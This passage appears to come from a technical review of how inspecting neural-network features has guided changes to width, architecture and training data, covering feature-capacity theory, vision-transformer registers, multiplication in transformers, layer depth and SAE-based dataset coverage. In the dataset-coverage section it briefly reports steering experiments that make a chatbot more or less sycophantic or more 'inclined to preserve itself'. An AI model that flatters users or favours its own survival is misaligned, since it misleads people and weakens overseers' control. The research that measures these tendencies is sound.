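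Their theorem states that the best network keeps the $m$ features with the largest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

which is frequency times strength. This follows because losing a feature adds exactly its utility to the total loss.

Suppose 92% of the training examples belong to a common task and 8% to a rare one, and each task has three features with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.92, 0.23 and 0.102, and the rare task's features have utilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.009. A network of width 3 keeps all three of the common task's features and learns nothing about the rare task.

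| Setting | Features kept (common, rare) | Error on common task | Error on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 3, rare share 8% | 3, 0 | 0 | 1.361 |
| Width 4, rare share 8% | 3, 1 | 0 | 0.361 |
| Width 3, rare share 15% | 2, 1 | 0.111 | 0.361 |

Adding one dimension restores the rare task's strongest feature. Raising the rare task's share to 15% also restores it, by lifting that feature's utility to 0.15 and lowering the utility of the common task's third feature to 0.094. Any share above 10% would be enough. The missing feature can therefore be restored either by adding capacity or by raising the rare task's share.

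Adding width doesn't harm the common task, but changing the data mixture makes the network lose that task's third feature. If the network will be used on the original mixture, the extra dimension lowers its average error from 0.109 to 0.029, while the change in data raises it to 0.131. Changing the data makes sense only if the rare task matters more than its 8% share suggests. To decide, a developer needs to know which common feature would be lost, and a feature-level explanation could in principle show this.

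Collecting more examples in the same proportions would change nothing, because the utilities would stay the same. The network is also large enough for the rare task, since a network of width 3 trained on that task alone would learn all three features.

Huang and colleagues checked the theorem on mixtures of 32 tasks. In the simplest version, each task had one feature, and a network of width $m$ learned almost exactly the $m$ most frequent tasks. When the tasks also differed in complexity, the network sometimes learned a feature of a rare task ahead of the weaker features of a more frequent one, so frequency alone did not predict the order. When they extended six runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the tasks that had not fit still did not fit.

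The sharp cut-off comes partly from the linear design. In the nonlinear toy models above, features can share dimensions, so a real network might represent the rare feature imprecisely instead of losing it completely.

### How common examples erase rare ones

The theorem describes the best possible network, but Huang and colleagues also wanted to know how training reaches it. Training uses the gradient from each batch of examples to change the weights and reduce the error on that batch. If the network is wide enough to learn the common tasks almost perfectly, their gradients become weak and leave the remaining dimensions unchanged. In a narrow network, the common tasks always have some error left, so their updates keep overwriting what the network has just learned about a rare task, which is called gradient interference.

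They illustrate it with a single neuron and two tasks. After an example of the rare task, the neuron's weights turn slightly towards that task, by an angle $\theta_0$. After $G$ further updates on the common task, the angle has shrunk to about

$$\theta_G \approx \theta_0\, e^{-2\eta G},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.001, a gap of 100 updates erases 18% of the progress and a gap of 1,000 erases 86%.

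To test this in larger networks, they withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough for the next batch to build on. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones much more.

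This suggests that spreading the rare examples evenly through training could help, without adding width or data. A feature that appears after each batch of relevant examples and then fades is a sign that the network is forgetting it. If the feature never appears, forgetting is a less likely explanation for its absence.

### Injected tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained models with the open OLMo design in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in width, which ranged from 64 to 4,096. The smallest had 8 layers and the others had 16.

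The experiment added two invented tasks at controlled frequencies, because nobody knows exactly how often a natural task occurs in web text. Each of 100 randomly chosen tokens had a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label that shows whether the first has the smaller value. In the modular addition task, they are followed by the token whose value is the sum of theirs, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs were used for training and half for testing, so memorising the training pairs was not enough to do well on the test. The frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

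Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones did, on both training and test pairs. The comparison task shows most clearly how the effect of size depended on frequency. With roughly 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task when they had the same loss on ordinary text, though larger models reached a given loss sooner. At one example per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another and levelled off at higher losses. Larger models also did better at that frequency when all the models had used the same amount of computing.

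A small model that levels off within 50,000 steps might still learn the task with more training. On modular addition, some of the larger models showed grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after the model has fitted the training examples. The million-step runs on the toy tasks are better evidence of a lasting limit, but they did not involve language models.

Next, the researchers looked for the features behind these results. In a model that had learned the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer that orders the tokens by hidden value. When they replaced the value along this direction with one from another example, the answer changed as predicted 96% of the time, which shows that the model uses the feature. For modular addition, they counted periodic patterns in the activations, which earlier research had shown to perform this kind of addition. Larger models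 and models that saw the task more often acquired both kinds of feature faster, and the presence of the features correlated closely with test accuracy.

These results support the theory, but they don't show that a developer could have made the diagnosis from a small model alone. The researchers identified the features in models that had already succeeded and then looked for them in the others. For the comparison task, they also compared model sizes at about 10 examples per batch, a frequency at which the smaller models were only slower to learn. A small model that lacked a feature at that point might have needed only longer training.

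Finally, they measured gradient interference on the comparison task, with 100 examples added every 100 batches. They selected the first-layer neurons with the largest task gradients and calculated the direction in which the task would push those neurons' weights. They compared this direction with the actual gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model. For the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely between batches.

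Ordinary text accounted for most of those swings. Its gradient had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 to the task direction in the 20-million-parameter model, compared with 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. On average, ordinary text pushed the small model's weights in the direction that helps the task, so the average of 0.10 is not in itself evidence of damage. The larger spread is more informative, because it means ordinary text disturbed the task's neurons several times more in the small model. This fits the idea that small models forget between examples, but the measurement covers only a selected group of neurons in one layer.

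Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models, models trained for much longer, or extreme task frequencies. In the language models, they varied only how often a task occurred, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They add that raising a task's frequency might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. This looks very likely for the comparison task. Each example takes up four tokens in a batch of about four million, so even 100 examples fill only 0.01% of the batch and displace very little other data. A developer who wants a network to recognise wicker sofas can't generate examples so easily, and would have to weigh the cost of more photographs against the cost of a wider network.

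## Architecture changes prompted by looking at features

Besides a network's width, a developer chooses how coarsely it samples an image, where it can store intermediate results, how information passes between layers and what the training objective rewards. Researchers have sometimes changed one of these after finding something odd in a network's features. Performance usually rose, but in several cases they had also changed something else, or a different remedy later worked as well.

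### Filters and strides in an image network

The best-known early case concerns AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) investigated what AlexNet's layers responded to. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across the image or the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a grid of numbers (a feature map) that records how well each position matches the filter. Some layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood.

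To see which pattern had caused a particular activation, Zeiler and Fergus worked backwards from it:

1. They set every other activation in that layer to zero.
2. They reversed the pooling by putting each number back where the maximum had come from, which they had recorded on the way up.
3. They replaced negative numbers with zero, as the network itself does.
4. They applied the layer's own filters in transposed form, which turns a feature back into the kind of input that produces it.

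Repeating the last three steps layer by layer leads back to pixels. The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the parts that drove the activation stand out. The researchers showed the nine strongest activations for each feature map. One map in the fifth layer responded to photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, and the reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background. As a check, the researchers covered the matching part of a photograph with a grey square, and the activity in the map dropped. The method shows only one activation at a time, so it misses anything that depends on several features together.

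In AlexNet's first layer, many filters matched very fine or very coarse patterns, and few matched anything in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a system samples fine detail too sparsely, such as the ripples on a striped shirt in a photograph. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the aliasing on the first layer, where the filters covered 11×11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time (a stride of 4). They reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. In the new network, fewer first-layer filters were inactive and the aliasing was gone.

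The new network was also more accurate. Its top-5 error on the validation photographs was 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which the right label is not among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from removing the aliasing, because filter size and stride changed together. The new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had left some out to fit on two graphics cards. Halving the first layer's stride also gives about four times as many filter positions, so even with smaller filters that layer does about 1.6 times as many multiplications.

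Zeiler and Fergus also tested both networks with some layers enlarged. Enlarging layers 3 to 5 of the new network reduced its error from 16.5% to 16.0%. They did not enlarge those layers in AlexNet, so the results don't show how much of the original 1.6-point improvement could have come from ordinary widening. Extra parameters did not help everywhere. Doubling the two large layers near the output left AlexNet at 18.1% and raised the new network's error to 17.0%.

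Looking at the filters saved some trial and error by pointing to a specific layer and a specific setting. But their results table also includes a rival entry by Howard with a lower test error, 13.5% against 14.8% for their best combination of networks. Howard's entry relied on data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the photographs, which does not require looking at the filters.

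### Storage space in vision transformers

Most newer image and language networks are transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token collect information from the others, in proportions that the network computes. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. An additional token, called the class token, collects a summary of the whole image.

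Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, investigated a weakness in DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. LOST, a method that uses a network's features to locate objects, worked much worse with DINOv2 than with its predecessor, DINO. Maps of DINOv2's attention showed bright spots in empty parts of the background. The tokens at these spots, roughly 2% of all tokens, had vectors about ten times as long as the others. These long vectors appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training.

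A linear probe recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an abnormal one. A probe that reconstructed the patch's pixels also did worse on abnormal tokens. However, a single abnormal token was enough to identify the model of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token.

Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network was storing information about the whole image in uninformative patches, overwriting their local content. They therefore added a few tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The network learns their starting values, can use them freely, and discards them at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

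"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares three kinds of model trained with and without registers, using the same recipe for each pair. The abnormal patches disappeared in all three when registers were added. In DINOv2, a register now held the information about the whole image, while the ordinary patches kept about as much local information as before. LOST's success rate on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, which learns from labels. LOST still did better with the original DINO, at 61.9%.

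With OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The likely reason, which Darcet and colleagues found, is that LOST used a part of OpenCLIP's attention computation in which the abnormal tokens barely showed up, so removing them could not help much. The explanation of those tokens was correct for OpenCLIP too, but they were not the cause of its errors on this task.

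Retraining a large model just to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that create the abnormal tokens. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer were consistently very active where those tokens appeared. To test whether these neurons were responsible, they copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The abnormal token then appeared at the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

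They could therefore append one blank token to an already trained network and move the abnormal activity into it. The table uses published DINOv2 models to compare this with training registers from the start.

| | LOST success rate | Segmentation score | Depth estimation error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 32.2 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 86.3 |
| With trained registers | 56.2 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 86.7 |
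| With one untrained register | 53.8 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 86.3 |

The untrained register gives most of the benefit, and because the network's weights are unchanged, the gain cannot come from a luckier training run. This supports the diagnosis better than the original comparison did. It also shows that Darcet and colleagues' remedy was more elaborate than necessary, because the network needed somewhere outside the image to store information but did not need to learn to use it during training.

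Setting the neurons responsible for the abnormal tokens to zero is a more obvious remedy, but when Jiang and colleagues tried it, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. The network depends on these tokens, even though they look like a defect.

Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to test whether an abnormal token erases the information in the patch beneath it. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph of an object if somebody has written the name of a different object on it. In one collection, such writing caused CLIP to misclassify 50.5% of the photographs. When the researchers moved the abnormal activity onto the patches containing the writing, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6%). So the local information does seem to be lost, as the probes had suggested.

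### What a transformer fails to learn about multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two small two-layer transformers, one that learned to multiply and one that did not. Both were trained on the same 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The first was trained with implicit chain of thought, in which the examples initially included the written working and each pass through the data removed a little more of it, until only the question and answer remained. It got every test product right. The second saw only questions and answers, and got about 1% of the products right, although it predicted 81% of the individual digits correctly.

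Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors $a_i$ and $b_j$. Digit $c_k$ of the product depends on a running sum $\hat{c}_k$, which includes the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the previous column:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

For 12 × 34, the ones column is 2×4 = 8. The tens column is 2×3 + 1×4 = 10, which gives a 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1×3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the product is 408. In a longer product, the middle digits combine the most pairs and also depend on all the columns to their right.

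Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured how the network's scores for each digit of the answer changed. In the successful network, the middle digits depended on all the factor digits they should. In the other network, some of these dependencies were missing. A linear probe also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network. That network's attention patterns showed that its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the sequence, and its second layer collected the results needed for the sum.

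The training curves fit this account. The network trained without the intermediate steps learned the first two digits and the last one almost immediately, and the third later. The other four never improved, even though by then they were the only source of error. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had settled into a solution that lacked the long-range links, and that the ordinary objective did nothing to move it out.

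Their remedy left the network almost unchanged but altered the training objective. They attached a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer (an attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel) and trained it to output the running sum. If $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$ for digit $k$, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2 ,$$

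where $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answer and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of products right, without seeing any written working. Its attention formed a similar pattern of storing and collecting products.

A 12-layer network trained with the ordinary objective still got only about 1% right and failed on the same middle digits, so moving to a larger network of this kind would not have fixed the failure. Size might still help in some cases, since Bai and colleagues also cite a 2-billion-parameter model from other researchers whose accuracy levelled off at 95%.

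The gain from 1% to 99% is too large to be chance, but it does not show that inspecting the network's internals was necessary. The extra loss gives the network the correct intermediate result for every digit, and implicit chain of thought had already shown that guidance on intermediate steps works. Someone who knew long multiplication could have suggested the running sum without inspecting the network, and the loss for each digit was enough to show which digits it was failing to learn. A useful control would train the same predictors on another intermediate quantity, such as the column sums without carries. If that worked equally well, the network needed help with intermediate steps in general rather than with the running sum in particular.

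*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing the need for long-range links to writing numbers in a single line. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid instead, each step of the calculation needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do it. In both explanations, the ordinary transformer fails to connect distant digits. But the first is a reason to change the objective and the second a reason to change the input format, and the missing links alone do not favour either explanation.

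### Whether later layers do new work

Language models have become deeper as they have grown, and several groups have looked inside them to see what the additional layers do. In most of these models, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

$h_\ell$ is the total before layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's own computation. Layer normalisation (LN) rescales the total to a standard size before the layer uses it, which is why the design is called Pre-LN. The total keeps growing with each layer, but all layers start training with outputs of about the same size, so later layers tend to change the total proportionally less.

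Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the relative size of each layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, and found that it dropped sharply about halfway through. They also skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the later layers' outputs changed. The outputs changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but little when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half also had almost no effect on later words, though it did affect the prediction of the current word. The late layers seem to make separate small corrections to that prediction rather than produce results for other layers to use.

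If a model used depth to work through a problem in steps, it should rely more on its later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in harder mathematics problems or in questions that combine more facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. Many of these tests used only ten or twenty examples at a time, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports underused layers in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

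Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones scored better even after controlling for other measures of size, so the extra layers are probably not wasted. A layer can reduce the error without doing a new kind of computation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* attributes the benefit of depth to similar layers averaging out one another's errors. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the width of the residual stream may be the bottleneck, because late layers that work independently need it to hold all their information at once, but they did not test this by widening a model.

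Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar observation. They removed layers one at a time from several open models and found that many of the later ones made almost no difference to MMLU scores. They argue that these layers could do useful work, but Pre-LN prevents them from learning to do it. As the residual stream grows, a late layer's output becomes so small in comparison that the layer does little more than pass its input on.

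To test whether this was the cause, Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. The later layers were the expendable ones in the Pre-LN model, while the early layers were expendable in the model that used the older arrangement of normalising after each addition. This test of a cause was better controlled than any in the AlexNet study.

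Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. This slows the growth of the residual stream, whose variance in the last layer of the small model reached about 25 instead of 175. Removing late layers now did more harm, so those layers were contributing more. In a 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 17.02 to 15.71. This is a drop in loss of 0.08 nats, about what the scaling formula predicts from doubling the size of such a model.

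However, Sun and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that much of the gain did not require the diagnosis. In the 130-million-parameter model, scaled initialisation, an older technique that gives some weights smaller starting values, lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04, while LayerNorm Scaling lowered it to 25.76. The older technique thus achieved about 70% of the improvement, although the variance in the late layers still grew substantially during training.

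Another group's retest was less favourable. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without LayerNorm Scaling. The loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without it. Scaling also made the later layers contribute less, the opposite of its intended effect. They trained on about 235 tokens per parameter, compared with about 9 for Sun and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, so the benefit may fade with longer training.

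Kapl and colleagues had more success growing a model during training, starting with a few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle ones. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Their own version of the method raised accuracy on math word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%, at the same loss and with less computation.

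Another result in the same study complicates this evidence that using late layers more improves reasoning. On a set of simple synthetic reasoning tasks, LayerNorm Scaling raised the score from 34.8% to 44.4% while using the late layers less. An existing method of growing the model used them more but reached only 40.9%. Greater use of late layers therefore does not reliably predict which remedy will help.

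Comparisons that hold the number of parameters fixed are the most useful evidence for a developer deciding whether to add layers. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters with different depths and widths, tuning the learning rate for each design. With standard Pre-LN, going from 16 layers to 32 narrower ones raised the loss from 2.759 to 2.782. Models with LayerNorm Scaling did not consistently improve with depth either.

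Two designs that change how layers pass on information did benefit from depth. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams and learn how to mix them, and their loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with the same change of shape. Full attention residuals let each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers in learned proportions, and their loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers, but at 1.6 billion parameters, only full attention residuals still showed a clear benefit.

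These figures also separate the effect of depth from that of the new design. With 16 layers, hyper-connections already had a loss 0.030 lower than standard Pre-LN, and doubling the number of layers reduced it by another 0.030, so half of their advantage came from the design. For full attention residuals, the design lowered the loss by only 0.008 with 16 layers, and the additional layers lowered it by another 0.033.

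A developer who adds layers without making them narrower faces an easier choice, because the model also gains parameters. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that standard Pre-LN improved up to 256 layers, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping its growth, kept improving up to 512 layers. This result fits Csordás and colleagues' suspicion that the stream is too narrow, but does not confirm it, because their measurements came from different models and nobody checked whether LayerRoPE's late layers had begun to do a new kind of computation.

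## Finding the features a training set lacks

A wider network or a better architecture helps little if the network has no training examples from which to learn how to use a feature. A network might represent wicker well and still fail on wicker sofas because its training photographs included none. A developer could use a list of such gaps, which an error curve cannot provide, to decide which examples to collect.

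In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to draw up this list for language models and automatically write examples of the missing features. Performance rose on all four of their main tasks, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from adding the missing features.

### Measuring feature coverage

They first trained an SAE on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The SAE had 65,536 features, of which at most 20 could be active at each token. For each feature, they collected the ten pieces of text that activated it most. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then summarised what the ten had in common and classified the feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. When the task was detecting harmful requests, it accepted a feature that activates on questions about whom to rob, and rejected one that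 activates only on the word "According".

The next step compares two collections of text. The anchor corpus represents the range of inputs the task involves, and the seed dataset is the training data the developer already has. A text activates a feature if the feature's highest value at any token exceeds a threshold. Let $F_{\text{anchor}}$ be the relevant features that at least one anchor text activates, and $F_{\text{data}}$ the relevant features that at least one text in the dataset activates. Then

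$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F_{\text{anchor}} \cap F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}, \qquad F_{\text{missing}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{data}}.$$

Here is an invented case with ten features.

| Features | Judged relevant | In anchor corpus | In seed dataset | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, weapons, threats, insults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Heroin, cheating in exams, self-harm | Yes | Yes | No | Missing |
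| Counterfeit money | Yes | No | No | Not counted |
| Dates, the word "According" | No | Yes | Yes | Ignored |

The anchor corpus contains seven relevant features and the dataset covers four of them, so coverage is 4/7, or 57%. New examples that activate two of the three missing features would raise coverage to 6/7, or 86%. The list of missing features doesn't include requests about counterfeit money, because the anchor corpus lacks them too.

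Li and colleagues justify this measure with a bound on how much worse a model does on the real task than on its generated training examples:

$$\text{Err} \le 2C\,\Delta_{\text{TV}} + \text{sampling error}$$

$C$ is the largest possible loss on one example, and $\Delta_{\text{TV}}$ is the distance between the distributions of real and generated texts, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. They argue that covering more features reduces this distance. But Err cannot exceed $C$, so the bound is uninformative once $\Delta_{\text{TV}}$ passes one half, and generated requests could easily differ that much from real ones. The evidence that coverage helps therefore has to come from the experiments.

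### Writing the missing examples

For the task of detecting harmful requests, the anchor corpus was 8,637 examples from a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The comparison left 214 missing features. For each one, the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model writes a few candidate requests from the feature's description.
2. The SAE measures how strongly each candidate activates the feature. The strongest and the weakest form a contrasting pair.
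3. The language model sees this pair and writes more candidates.
4. A filter discards candidates that do not activate the feature above the threshold, and the strongest of the rest join the training set.

For the robbery feature, this produced a request for advice on what to steal from a rich neighbour's house.

Showing the model a contrasting pair raised the share of features that the generated requests activated from 69.6% to 81.8%. These percentages appear to be shares of the 214 missing features rather than of all features in the anchor corpus, since 175 out of 214 is 81.8%. They count any activation above zero. At a threshold of 1, the figure falls to 45.8%, so more than half of the missing features were either absent from the new data or only weakly active in it.

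### Gains on four tasks

Li and colleagues tested the harmful-request detector on 2,853 real requests, of which 7.3% were harmful. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the detector ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Random ranking would score about 7%.

In reward modelling, a model predicts which of two replies people prefer. In behaviour steering, the researchers use examples to find a direction in activation space, then add or subtract it to make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, or more or less inclined to preserve itself. In instruction following, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with its own and picks the better ones. Each rival method generated the same number of examples as the researchers' own.

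| Task | Baseline | Full human-made dataset | Best rival method | Examples for missing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AUPRC, %) | 39.0 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Reward modelling (accuracy, %) | 62.9 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Steering sycophancy (points) | 16.7 | 28.0 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering survival instinct (points) | −2.0 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Instruction following (win rate, %) | 1.8 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

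The lead over the best rival is largest for the two steering tasks, at 19.4 and 16.7 points. But those results are fragile, because only five features were missing for sycophancy and seven for survival instinct, and only three generated examples passed the filter. For instruction following, the lead is 10.2 points, and the win rate is nearly double the best rival's. For harmful requests, the lead is 3.8 points, about one standard deviation between runs.

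With 2,000 examples, the method also reached about the same win rate that Magpie, another way of generating data, reached with 300,000. This comparison is only rough, because Li and colleagues took the Magpie figure from the original paper and did not repeat the training. Their comparison using equal numbers of examples is more useful, and in it Magpie's win rate was 6.7%.

Elsewhere in the paper, the same Llama model gains only 10.2 points on harmful requests, from 39.0 to 49.1, instead of 23.6, because less of the network was trained. The 23.6-point gain comes from LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices throughout the network. In most of the paper's other tests on this task, only the final classifier was trained, which limits how much the model can adapt.

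The baseline is 38.97 ± 2.74 in both settings. Two baselines trained in such different ways are unlikely to match to two decimal places, so the researchers probably used one baseline for both. If so, part of the 23.6-point gain comes from LoRA itself. The full human-made dataset gives a rough idea of how much, since it scored 44.3 with only the classifier trained and 49.6 with LoRA. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between methods within one setting.

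### Breadth of coverage or number of examples

Training sets with higher coverage produced better detectors of harmful requests (correlation 0.95), and the correlation for the other tasks ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Ordinary measures of variety were much worse predictors of performance. For example, the share of distinct words had a correlation of −0.58 with AUPRC, so a more varied vocabulary went with worse detection.

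But these training sets came from different generation methods, so they differed in many ways besides coverage. Li and colleagues ran a better test on their own data, covering 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. They did this once with one example per feature and once with 200 examples in total, where the number of examples per feature fell from about three to one as coverage increased. AUPRC rose with coverage in both versions. Raising the number of examples to 200 without covering more features helped only a little.

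Coverage therefore matters beyond the amount of data, but the choice of model that writes the examples can matter as much. With only the classifier trained, AUPRC rose from a baseline of 39.0 to 45.6 when the examples covered 30% of the missing features, 46.6 at 60% and 49.1 at 100%. The first 30% of the features thus brought about two thirds of the gain. Using GPT-4o mini instead of Llama to write the examples lowered AUPRC from 49.1 to 44.9, a bigger loss than leaving out 70% of the missing features.

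Counting a feature as covered if a single example activates it worked about as well as weighted measures of coverage. The simple count gave an AUPRC of 62.6, compared with 61.7 when coverage was weighted by how often each feature was active and 63.0 when it was weighted by strength of activation. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, a feature's frequency and strength determine whether a narrow network keeps it. The model here already had the features, so it may have needed only a few examples to connect them to the task.

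### Missing from the dataset, not from the network

The SAE could find these features only because Llama's activations already contained them. "Missing" means they appear in the anchor corpus but not in the seed dataset. Of the four readings at the start, this is closest to a feature that is present but unused. For example, if a developer trains only the final classifier and no training example activates the "asks about heroin" feature, training is unlikely to connect that feature with the answer "harmful".

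But the procedure does not use the model's mistakes, so it cannot show that a missing feature causes any of them. One could test this by checking whether the baseline fails to detect harmful requests that activate the missing features, and whether training on the new examples corrects those errors more than others.

Li and colleagues ran a control on the choice of features. Using LoRA, they generated examples for randomly chosen SAE features and got an AUPRC of 50.6, compared with 62.6 for missing features. When they instead clustered ordinary activations, without an SAE, and wrote examples for under-represented clusters, they got only 45.6. So random features account for about half the gain over the baseline and do about as well as several rival methods.

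The other 12 points are the best evidence that the list of missing features was useful. Their meaning depends on which features the random draw included. If it drew from all 65,536 features, most of those drawn would have nothing to do with harmful requests, and the control would mainly show that relevant examples work better than irrelevant ones. A stricter control would use relevant features that the seed dataset already covers.

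The list of missing features also may not identify what a particular network needs, because neither of these networks did best with features from its own SAE. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, another open model, improved more with missing features from Llama's SAE than with those from its own, by 1.6 to 5.1 points depending on which model wrote the examples. When Llama was trained, features from a third model, Mistral, worked best.

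Li and colleagues conclude that the models share a feature space, and that a weaker model can have more informative features than a stronger one. A more ordinary explanation is that Llama's SAE may simply have given a better list of topics to write about, since Qwen's had the fewest clearly harmful features, which they attribute to Qwen's safety training. Under either explanation, the method identifies topics to cover more than it diagnoses problems in one particular network.

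The list also depends on which features GPT-4o mini judges relevant. Two human annotators agreed with it on 84% to 86% of the features they checked. When the researchers reversed 20% of the relevance labels, AUPRC fell from 62.6 to 59.7, so scattered errors do limited harm. Systematic errors could do more harm. GPT-4o mini counted lists of cooking ingredients as evidence of instruction following, and users' insults such as "How incompetent are you?" as a sign of the chatbot's survival instinct.

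After training on the new examples, they repeated the whole procedure and found 113 more missing features, and AUPRC rose from 61.1 to 64.2. A developer could continue with more rounds, though the gain was already much smaller than in the first.

### Mathematics and code

On school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), the gains were small.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
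|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.78% | 84.53% | 12.21% | 12.21% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.73% | 62.24% | 6.87% | 8.40% |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.29% | 85.60% | 10.69% | 11.45% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the gains amount to 10, 20 and 4 more correct answers. The LiveCodeBench percentages fit a test of 131 problems, which would make the gains 0, 2 and 1.

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on computation spread over many layers, which an SAE on a single layer cannot capture. The multiplication networks in the previous section are an example. Their training data included plenty of every digit, so a list of missing features would have been short or empty, but one of the networks lacked a way to combine the digits over several steps.

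### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

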